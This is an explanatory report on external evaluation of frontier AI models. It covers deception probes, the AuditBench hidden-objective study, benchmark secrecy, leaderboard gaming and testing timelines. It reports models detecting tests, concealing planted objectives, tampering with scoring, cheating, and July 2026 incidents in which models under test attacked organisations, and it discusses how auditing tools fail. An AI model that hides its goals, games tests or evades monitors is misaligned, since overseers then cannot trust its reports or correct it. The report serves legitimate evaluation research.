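Activations may show that a model has recognised something it never writes down. Researchers often look for this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. To build one for deception, they record a model's activations while it plays an honest character and then a dishonest one. They train the classifier to tell the two apart, then run it on activations from a real test.

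Casper and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis can also provide evidence that a model lacks a flaw, such as pandering to users' political views. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a user has revealed that they are conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be pandering to those views. This is stronger evidence than any list of prompts on which the model behaved well.

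Apollo Research relies on Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 0.8% rate of test awareness in what the model wrote and a 6.5% rate of unwritten awareness in its activations. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness, in Mythos Preview and in Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. This result is more convincing than the 6.5% figure because the behaviour changed when Anthropic changed the signals. The 6.5% figure depends on how accurate the tools for analysing activations are, and nobody has a true count to check it against.

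In the sandbagging game, the probes were right about Cedar, but the blue team largely ignored them. Cedar had high deception scores on many tests, and no other model's scores were so consistently high. But the probes also responded to other models' odd habits, and the team wasn't sure what they were detecting. The team tested the probes on Oak before relying on them and found that they were useless there. The team had all the access it needed to use probes on Cedar, but it lacked a reason to trust them.

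Researchers have also tested whether people can find an objective deliberately planted in a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing what the trainers wanted) and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. This shows that investigators can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to rank different kinds of access. The same people also can't repeat the search once they know the answer.

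Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. The investigator questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

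With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One has the model continue a plain text outside the chat format, another has it write the user's next message, and the third has it continue from an opening the tester wrote. In each case, a second AI model supplied a wide range of prompts. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than chat. The investigator often used them poorly, and it never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

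The white-box tools had mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, their average success was three to four percentage points lower than chat's. A tool that pushes activations towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, because models admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed false leads.

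White-box tools sometimes made a large difference. In tests on one model biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in plain language. But the investigator also found it in 15 of 16 runs with each of two of the best black-box tools.

AuditBench is good evidence that deeper access doesn't automatically give truer results. Noisy white-box tools distracted the investigator from questions that would have worked, even though an evaluator with white-box access can still send prompts and so, in principle, should never do worse. A human expert or a stronger model might use the same tools better. Apollo Research argues that training can change what a model writes more easily than it can suppress signals in its activations. AuditBench gives some reason to doubt this, since the advantage of white-box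 tools disappeared after tougher training, even though that training targeted only confessions.

The way the researchers planted the behaviours could have favoured either kind of tool. Narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces in the activations than a flaw that develops during normal training, which should have helped the white-box tools. But half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which suits plain-text continuation. Plain-text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of runs on those models, while its gains on the others were modest at best. All the main results also come from one base model, and nobody knows which planting method produces behaviours most like the flaws of future frontier models.

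The best black-box tools also rely on abandoning the chat format or writing the start of the model's answer, which many chat interfaces don't allow. Evaluators would have to ask for these options, but a developer could grant them without exposing the weights.

Prompting also has the practical advantage that evaluators can reuse the same methods on different models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that this is possible because black-box methods don't depend on how a model works inside. Some white-box tools need new work for each model. The blue team in the sandbagging game didn't use sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret, because it would have had to train them for each model.

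### When a behaviour arose

An evaluator with access to checkpoints could find out at which stage of training a behaviour appeared. If a model starts to deceive users only after a particular round of reinforcement learning, the developer has a good idea of where to look for the cause. Early checkpoints might also be worse at recognising tests, so evaluators could compare their behaviour with the finished model's.

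Both uses are plausible, but there is little evidence of how much they would help. Charnock and colleagues include checkpoints in the lowest of their three access levels but don't cite an experiment that measures their value. An evaluator advising on a release still needs the final version of the model.

The evidence is so uneven that evaluators would struggle to prove in advance that each kind of access is worth its risk. Apollo Research proposes a rule that doesn't require this proof. If a developer's own evaluators relied on some kind of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Anthropic, for example, would have to let outsiders suppress test awareness in Claude, because it does this in its own tests. But a developer that tests its models badly would have to give outsiders very little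 access.

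## How can evaluators keep their tests secret and hard to game?

Deep access to a model is of little use to an evaluator if the developer has already seen the test, because a model trained on the questions may simply recall the answers. Developers train models on text from large parts of the internet, so this can happen by accident. Evaluators therefore keep some questions private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators' need for secrecy has received much less attention than developers' need.

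Evaluators may also want to hide how they score a test. If a developer knows that the score counts only the share of dangerous requests a filter catches, the developer can get a perfect score with a filter that blocks every request, including harmless ones.

Some test items contain dangerous information. Graders need correct answers to questions that check whether a model can help someone make a virus more transmissible or solve a problem in building a nuclear weapon. A collection of these answers would be useful to the people evaluators worry about, and even the questions may reveal which steps experts consider hard. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a leaked cybersecurity test set, which could damage national security. A leak would be even more damaging for government institutes that use classified knowledge.

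A test result can mislead in four ways. The developer may train the model on the test questions, try many private versions and report only the best score, or submit a version that differs from the one it releases. The model may also recognise the test and change its behaviour without the developer's help. Keeping the questions secret is a good defence only against training on them.

### Training on the test

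The best-known dispute over who could see a test concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath. A new version of the FrontierMath paper published that day acknowledged OpenAI's support.

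According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the benchmark's problems. It had the statements and solutions of all but 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch gave these details in January 2025, after *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

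Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch commented on the LessWrong post that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor to FrontierMath doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether it was kept and developers often don't notice what they are training on. Another commenter replied that breaking a written promise would at least carry a bigger legal risk if a whistleblower came forward.

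Several commenters also pointed out that a developer can exploit a test without training on it, by running every experimental version of a model on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. The score then gradually stops being independent evidence of the model's ability.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch was still preparing that set when OpenAI announced the score, so it could not yet check it.

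Withholding only the solutions is also weak protection, since a developer with the problem statements could pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch withheld more of Tier 4, a later and harder set. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20.

### What a held-out score can show

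Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 80 of 100 public questions correctly but only 60 of 100 comparable held-out questions. The gap is 20 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = √0.004 ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 points. The gap is more than three times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 32 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the held-out 60% is the better estimate of how the model would do on new questions of this kind.

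The gap doesn't show that the developer cheated. The public questions may have entered the training data by accident, or the developer may have used them to choose between versions. The held-out questions may also be harder, though an evaluator can guard against this by writing all 200 questions first and then deciding at random which to publish. To find the cause, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as the model reproducing a published solution word for word, or the results of a search of the training data.

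A small gap between the two scores is weak evidence. With scores around 70%, each set would need roughly 670 questions for a 5-point gap to be twice its standard error. If the held-out questions have leaked too, both scores may be too high and the gap may disappear.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report results for two OpenAI models that show how hard real gaps are to interpret.

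| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, but the standard error is about 7.5 points. On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems Epoch had never given OpenAI. Epoch does not consider either of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant.

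The Tier 4 results are some evidence that OpenAI's access gave its models no large advantage. But the 20 held-out problems may be easier, which would hide a modest advantage on the other 28. Epoch could check this by comparing how other developers' models score on the two groups. If those models show the same gap as OpenAI's, it probably comes from a difference in the problems' difficulty.

Secrecy also makes errors in a test harder to find, because few outsiders can check the questions, whereas anyone can report errors in a public test. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

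Evaluators can also check a developer's reported scores by repeating the test themselves. Epoch AI did this for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found no significant differences for the top models. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%. This suggests that developers report such scores honestly. But repeating a test can't reveal whether a model was trained on it, because that would raise both scores.

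### Picking the best of many versions

A developer that never sees the questions can still inflate its score by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The paper found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The site did not require developers to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

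The best of several scores is too high on average because every score contains some luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, which ran the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. They do, since each extends roughly 20 points either side of its score, so the experiment gives no reason to think the rating system was faulty. But a developer that can choose the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise.

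The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues' simulations are a poor guide because they show a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expected the gain to disappear as new votes came in.

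A rough calculation gives a figure between these. If the experiment's intervals are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena's lower figure would be right if the scores had about half as much noise, as they would with more votes.

LMArena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is good for users. That is reasonable if one version really is better and the developer releases it, but the winner may only be better at pleasing Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions similar to Arena's. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied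 that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the gain may not carry over to the site.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies, but LMArena said that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that it let any developer test as many versions as the site had room for.

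The site, now called Arena, still allows multiple private versions. Its rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as of April 2026, treat a score from private testing as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. This removes much of the luck, but it doesn't show how many versions the developer dropped. Arena also still gives developers conversation data from their private tests.

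A developer would want a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, and could therefore submit several versions of a model and release the one that happened to look safest. An evaluator could counter this by recording every version it tests and giving the chosen version a new set of questions.

### When people use a different model from the one tested

Meta's Llama 4 release in April 2025 caused a separate dispute because the model Meta entered on Chatbot Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", differed from the Maverick model that people could download. Willison (2025) reproduces LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the customised model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted. In Meta's defence, Heise's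 *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid custom versions and that the name included the word "Experimental". Arena now requires developers who give the public early access to a model on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release.

Researchers have developed ways to check such a promise from a model's answers. Most of this work concerns companies that host other developers' models and could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the checker sends each prompt once to the API and several times to a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the API's answer among the copy's answers by score. If the API runs the same model, its ranks across many prompts should be evenly distributed.

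*API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each returned answer would be if it came from the claimed model. Honest services differ in settings such as how much randomness they allow, but these differences shift all the answers together, while occasionally substituting another model affects only some of them. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16 in API charges, the method wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a service had replaced 10% of its answers with another model's, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

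Both methods require a trusted copy of the model, which an outside evaluator of a closed model doesn't have. The evaluator could save answers from the pre-release test and compare them with the public version's. But the developer may have had good reasons to change the model since then, and a statistical difference wouldn't show whether the change mattered for safety. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify a model from the summaries of its reasoning alone, because outside auditors usually can't control the model's settings or see its logs.

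A dishonest company could also answer the evaluator's questions with the right model and everyone else's with another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this among the evasions that make substitution hard to detect. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognised the official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signs, and used the full emission controls only during the test. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

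The experiments on o3 and Claude suggest that a capable model can detect a test without help from a dishonest developer. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because a model that has never seen a task may still detect that the company and network in it are invented. Evaluators can make tests resemble ordinary use and send them from accounts that the developer can't identify. Anonymous accounts don't work for an unreleased model or one with reduced safeguards, because the developer has to know who is getting that access.

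### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues use sets to describe the conflict between the two sides' secrets. The developer, M, has information I_M, and the evaluator, E, has information I_E. The developer wants to hide P_M, a part of I_M, from the evaluator, and the evaluator wants to hide P_E, a part of I_E, from the developer. The evaluator needs R_E from the developer, and the developer needs R_M from the evaluator.

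A privacy problem arises when the evaluator needs information that the developer wants to hide, or when the developer needs information that the evaluator wants to hide. If both are true, the problem is mutual. Information here includes models, datasets and assurances, such as confirmation that a particular version is the one on sale.

| Information | Why its holder wants to hide it | Why the other side may need it |
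|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations (developer) | Theft and copying | Stronger tests of the model |
| Architecture and training methods (developer) | Advantage to competitors | Explaining why a behaviour occurs |
| Training data (developer) | Cost, personal data, copyright claims | Checking whether the model has seen the test |
| Exact model version (developer) | May reveal technical details; leaves room to swap versions | Knowing that the result applies to the released model |
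| Test items (evaluator) | Training on the test; hazardous content | Checking that the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits |
| Methods and scoring (evaluator) | Gaming | Helping the evaluator test the model well |

The developer needs to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and protecting confidential material, but it rarely needs to see the test items. The simplest way for it to check is to watch the tests. The incidents of July 2026, in which models under test attacked real organisations, make the demand to watch more reasonable. If someone else could give the developer the same assurance, the evaluator could keep its test items private.

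An ordinary API keeps the model's weights on the developer's servers, but the evaluator has to send every question there, where the developer can record it. Encrypting the connection hides the questions from outsiders but not from the developer, because the model must be able to read them. When Epoch tests an OpenAI model on held-out problems this way, it has to reveal the problem statements but keeps the solutions hidden.

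Many proposals for deeper access could expose evaluators' tests to the developer. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the methods Casper and colleagues suggested for white-box testing all keep the model on the developer's servers. Another proposal lets evaluators run their own code on a model only after the developer has read and approved the code.

Evaluators also have little power to insist on privacy, since the developer can leave a voluntary agreement without penalty. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written law could reverse the imbalance and force developers to expose their models.

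Letting the developer see the test could help the evaluator find more problems. After ARC's early evaluation of Claude, Anthropic said it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give evaluators more access and information, though evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows. As a compromise, the developer could help with practice tasks while the evaluator keeps the final tasks private.

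### Remedies that need no new technology

A developer can promise not to log an evaluator's prompts, and some already offer certain customers "zero data retention". Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get these terms, or whether anyone could verify that a developer kept to them. The evaluator therefore has to trust the developer's word and its engineers' competence. The contract should also forbid the developer from using the questions to choose between versions of a model, since a ban on training with them would still allow this. Missing logs would be a serious problem after an incident, so the evaluator would have to keep complete records itself.

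An evaluator can limit the damage from a leak by disclosing only part of its test. It can publish a few sample questions and describe the subject of the rest, or show the developer some questions and hold back others. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests and is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, keeps a "semi-private" set for models it tests through a developer's API. It tested o3 on such a set and did not send its fully private questions through the API. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports semi-private scores. Readers have to trust that the hidden questions resemble the published ones, and the semi-private set becomes less trustworthy each time it is sent to another developer's servers.

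Evaluators can also replace questions after use, so that a leak spoils only one round of testing. This requires less trust in the developer, but readers must trust the evaluator to make each new set as difficult as the last. Writing new questions is also expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that the original FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Hazardous questions remain dangerous to leak even after evaluators replace them.

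Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a cheaper approach for mathematics, based on 68 public problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. When Epoch tests a later model, it can exclude any problem solved before the model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This depends on the developer giving the correct end date. It also wouldn't suit most tests for dangerous abilities, because their questions need known answers and can't be published.

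Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. It could confirm to the developer that the questions stay within the agreed limits, and to the evaluator that the model is the right version. Both sides would have to trust its staff and security, and the developer would have to give up some control. Holding both sides' secrets would also make the intermediary an attractive target for thieves. Secure hardware is meant to provide the same assurances without either side having to trust an intermediary's staff.

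## How much time does a sound evaluation need?

An evaluator can write its questions months in advance, but it can't run them until the developer provides a model, and by then the developer usually has a release date in mind. An extra week of testing may allow a competitor to release first. Charnock and colleagues point out that short evaluations help developers meet their deadlines and take up little staff time, whereas longer ones need more supervision.

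Evaluators need time to repeat runs, fix faulty tests and read transcripts. In November 2025, METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final model. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later, on November 14.

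The evaluation took two weeks in all, but METR had only two days between the warning and the draft. Apart from tests of early checkpoints, it collected every result in the published report after the warning. It may have added some of those results between the draft and publication on November 19.

METR also had to check its results for cheating and problematic tasks. It used another AI model to search 385 runs for cheating, then had people read the 27 flagged runs, 14 of which they judged to be genuine cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the evaluated model's time horizon, METR's usual measure of task length, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also found seven problematic tasks, and excluding them raised its time horizon estimate by about 45 minutes.

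Neither correction changed METR's conclusion that the model posed little risk of the kinds METR studied. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. An evaluator that ran the same tests without time to read the transcripts could have published a badly misleading number.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could not finish a like-for-like comparison of different scaffolds. It looked for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning of only 81 runs, and hoped to extend this check to all its main tests in future.

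### A throughput calculation

Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator has 200 tasks and wants the model to attempt each one eight times. Each run takes four hours, and the developer's limits allow 50 runs at once. The machine time is

(200 × 8 × 4) / 50 = 6,400 / 50 = 128 hours,

or about 5.3 days.

Evaluators may need as many as eight attempts at a task because models behave differently from one attempt to the next. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of all attempts. On one task, speeding up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. If that is the true rate for the task, an evaluator would have seen the tampering 37% of the time with two attempts and 85% of the time with eight.

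Small changes to the arrangement have a large effect on the schedule:

| Change | Calculation | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,400 hours ÷ 50 | 5.3 days |
| The developer allows only 25 runs at once | 6,400 hours ÷ 25 | 10.7 days |
| The developer replaces the model after four days | 4 days + 5.3 days | 9.3 days |
| Both of these | 4 days + 10.7 days | 14.7 days |
| The developer allows 200 runs at once | 6,400 hours ÷ 200 | 1.3 days |

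A developer can cause the same delay by capping tokens per minute. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, but found that tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. If every run in the example uses 5 million tokens, the whole test uses 8 billion, or just over a million a minute. A cap of 500,000 a minute would stretch the test from 5.3 days to about 11.

The people running the evaluation need time too. Suppose they spend three days on elicitation, then find faults in 20 tasks and rerun them, which takes another half a day of machine time. If a monitor flags 7% of the runs, as METR's did, three people reading the 112 flagged transcripts at half an hour each need a little over two working days. With two more days to write the report, the evaluation takes about 13 days, or about 23 with the lower limit and the late model change. Reading all 1,600 transcripts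 would take the three reviewers more than six weeks.

About two weeks is therefore reasonable for a test that already exists, provided little goes wrong. Designing a new test takes longer, and the EU Code's 20 business days allow more time for that. A developer in a hurry could raise the evaluator's limits, which takes more computing power but doesn't delay the release. But even with 200 runs at once, the example would take nearly nine days, because people still have to prepare the test and interpret the results.

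### How long evaluators have had

Published durations for recent models range from under a week to about two weeks. The figures below come from METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's system card, Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's post on GPT-4.5, and the paper by Charnock and colleagues.

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | Access to an earlier checkpoint one week before release |
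| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, on earlier checkpoints |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Outside evaluators | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and UK AISI | Less than a week, or one week (the paper gives both) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks, including the late warning about a bug |

METR's June 2026 post on Sol lists the access OpenAI provided but omits how long the evaluation lasted. Readers can't tell from it whether more time would have produced a firmer estimate.

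In a July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers for the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had received before a release. OpenAI, answering about o3, chose "more than two weeks", which is consistent with METR's 15 days. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, chose "more than three weeks". xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing of its model for dangerous abilities.

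Zhipu's answer is hard to rely on because the company wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with evaluators and preferred not to name them. The question also covers only the longest access given, so a developer that gave one evaluator four weeks and five others three days could truthfully report four weeks.

The answers also suggest that limits on use are a practical problem. OpenAI said it gave evaluators higher quotas than ordinary customers but still capped their use, while Zhipu reported no limits. In a later edition, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one developer reported more than three and up to five weeks of access, also with raised but capped quotas. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, four of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition, declined to answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even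 as capabilities grow* (2026).

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (summarised for Semafor in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes one who called the change "reckless". OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and testing "near final" models. Automation can shorten much of the work, but METR's monitor was wrong about 13 of the 27 runs it flagged, so people still had to check them.

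*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) draws on eight sources, who described the time given to OpenAI's own staff as well as to outside groups. The newspaper report is therefore evidence of general pressure to test faster, but it doesn't show how much time each outside evaluator lost.

A few days later, METR wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple scaffolds, and that more elicitation might raise the scores (Briefly, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*). METR did not mean that it had less time than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model, according to a correction reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, so its statement should not be read as confirming the cuts.

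In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 had gone through its "most extensive evaluation period yet" before general release. It had first offered the model to a limited group, and during that preview it worked with expert organisations and trusted partners to test the safeguards. OpenAI didn't say in that statement how many days any outside evaluator had. A limited preview allows more testing before most customers get the model, but the first users have it before that testing is complete.

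### Starting on an early checkpoint

A developer can give evaluators more time without moving the release date by letting them start on an early checkpoint. Evaluators can use that time to check their own tasks for faults. According to its log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR did this by reading an early checkpoint's failed runs. The work remained useful when the model changed, because a task that requires a tool the model doesn't have, for example, is faulty whichever version attempts it.

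Evaluators can also use the early period to get answers from the developer. METR sent OpenAI a questionnaire the day after it received the first checkpoint, asking, for example, whether OpenAI had suppressed any relevant abilities. OpenAI answered the most critical questions five days later. If METR had waited for the final model before asking, it might not have had the answers in time for its draft.

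Scores are much less likely to carry over. Further training may give the final model new abilities or change how often it cheats, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly within the 20 business days before release. OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints and final candidates of o3, but METR's 15 days of work covered earlier checkpoints. Its results were therefore good evidence about versions close to the released model, but somewhat weaker evidence about the released model itself.

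A partial retest can reduce this uncertainty. In the throughput example, the evaluator could test an early checkpoint on all 200 tasks, then run 40 of them eight times on the final model. The retest would take about 26 hours. With 320 runs on each version, the standard error of the difference in success rates is at most

√(0.25 / 320 + 0.25 / 320) ≈ 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. A difference of less than about 8 points could easily be chance. The retest would therefore catch a large overall change, but it could miss a new ability that matters only in the other 160 tasks.

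Early checkpoints are useful even if the developer is in no hurry. OpenAI acknowledges in its o3 system card that tests on a fully trained model give only limited assurance of safety, and mentions testing during development as one possible remedy.

### Periodic review of the company

METR has also questioned whether release is the right deadline. Its January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, argues that a model can cause harm during training or internal use. An AI agent could sabotage the company's research, copy its own weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters, and a test shortly before release would come too late to prevent this. METR compares this to research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security begins long before anyone deploys a product. It also objects that developers who keep a model secret until release expose the public to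 risk without the public's knowledge or consent.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's test environments, supports the argument that a model can do harm without any customer using it. But the argument is weaker for misuse by customers, because they can't misuse a model they don't have, and only the release version has the safeguards meant to stop them.

An evaluator can address the earlier dangers by reviewing the whole company at regular intervals, examining internal models, incidents and monitoring without delaying a particular release. METR conducted one such review in February and March 2026, which led to its Frontier Risk Report, and gives August to October as the dates for a second.

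The obvious drawback of periodic review is that a model may be released between reviews. Sol came out on June 26, almost three months after the first exercise ended and more than a month before the second began. METR evaluated it separately before the launch. If periodic review had replaced that evaluation, outsiders might not have noticed Sol's unusually high rate of cheating until August.

A reviewer can try to cover the months after an evaluation with a forecast. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated how quickly the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing and projected the trend six months ahead. It assumed that OpenAI might already have been using a similarly capable model internally for 60 days. Its pessimistic estimate, the 97.5th percentile of its projections, was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even a 20-hour time horizon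 too low for a model to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive independently of humans, the two dangers it was assessing.

The forecast assumed no exceptional breakthrough in algorithms and no unusually large increase in computing power. METR acknowledged that either could break the trend, and hoped to work with developers to notice this early. A periodic review would therefore need a rule for starting an extra evaluation when a model improves faster than expected. That rule would be hard to apply to a model like Sol, whose score was so uncertain.

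METR also still tests individual models. According to its list of updates, it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, during the second periodic exercise.

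## What does an auditor need besides the model?

A review of a whole company has to check claims that no test of a model can confirm. Suppose a developer claims, "Our safeguards cover all internal use." An auditor could send 1,000 forbidden requests to the main in-house model and find that the filters blocked them all. A single request getting through would have disproved the claim, but this result shows only that the filters worked on that model with that day's settings. The auditor still doesn't know which other models the staff can use, or whether those models have filters.

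Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it. They describe four ways to make this error. A developer runs many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one. Settings also change, so a result can go out of date when someone relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of a system that chains many tools together. And a well-defended public API does little to protect a model if its weights sit on a poorly defended server.

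To check the claim about internal use, the auditor needs a list of everything that runs on the developer's computers. Suppose the list has 20,000 jobs, and the auditor picks 60 at random and finds the safeguards switched on in every one. If 5% of all jobs lacked safeguards, the chance of this result would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of jobs lack safeguards, but that could still be nearly 1,000 jobs.

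This also assumes that the list is complete. The auditor could check that by comparing the listed jobs with the total use of the developer's chips. If the chips ran for 100 million hours and the listed jobs account for 92 million, the developer still has to explain the other 8 million. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. They consider it technically difficult and expect auditors to accept the developer's figures without verifying them in lighter audits.

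### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | What staff are supposed to do and who is responsible | Whether anyone follows them |
| Training records | What the developer rewarded or penalised, and how much computing power it used | How the finished model behaves |
| Evaluation transcripts | Whether a reported score reflects what happened in the test | Whether the developer left out other tests |
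| Incident logs | What has gone wrong and how staff responded | Incidents that nobody noticed or recorded |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | Anything the interviewees don't know or won't discuss |
| Unredacted reports | Whether the public version omits something important | Whether the underlying data are correct |
| Experiments run on request | Answers that existing records can't provide | Questions the developer has no time or wish to pursue |

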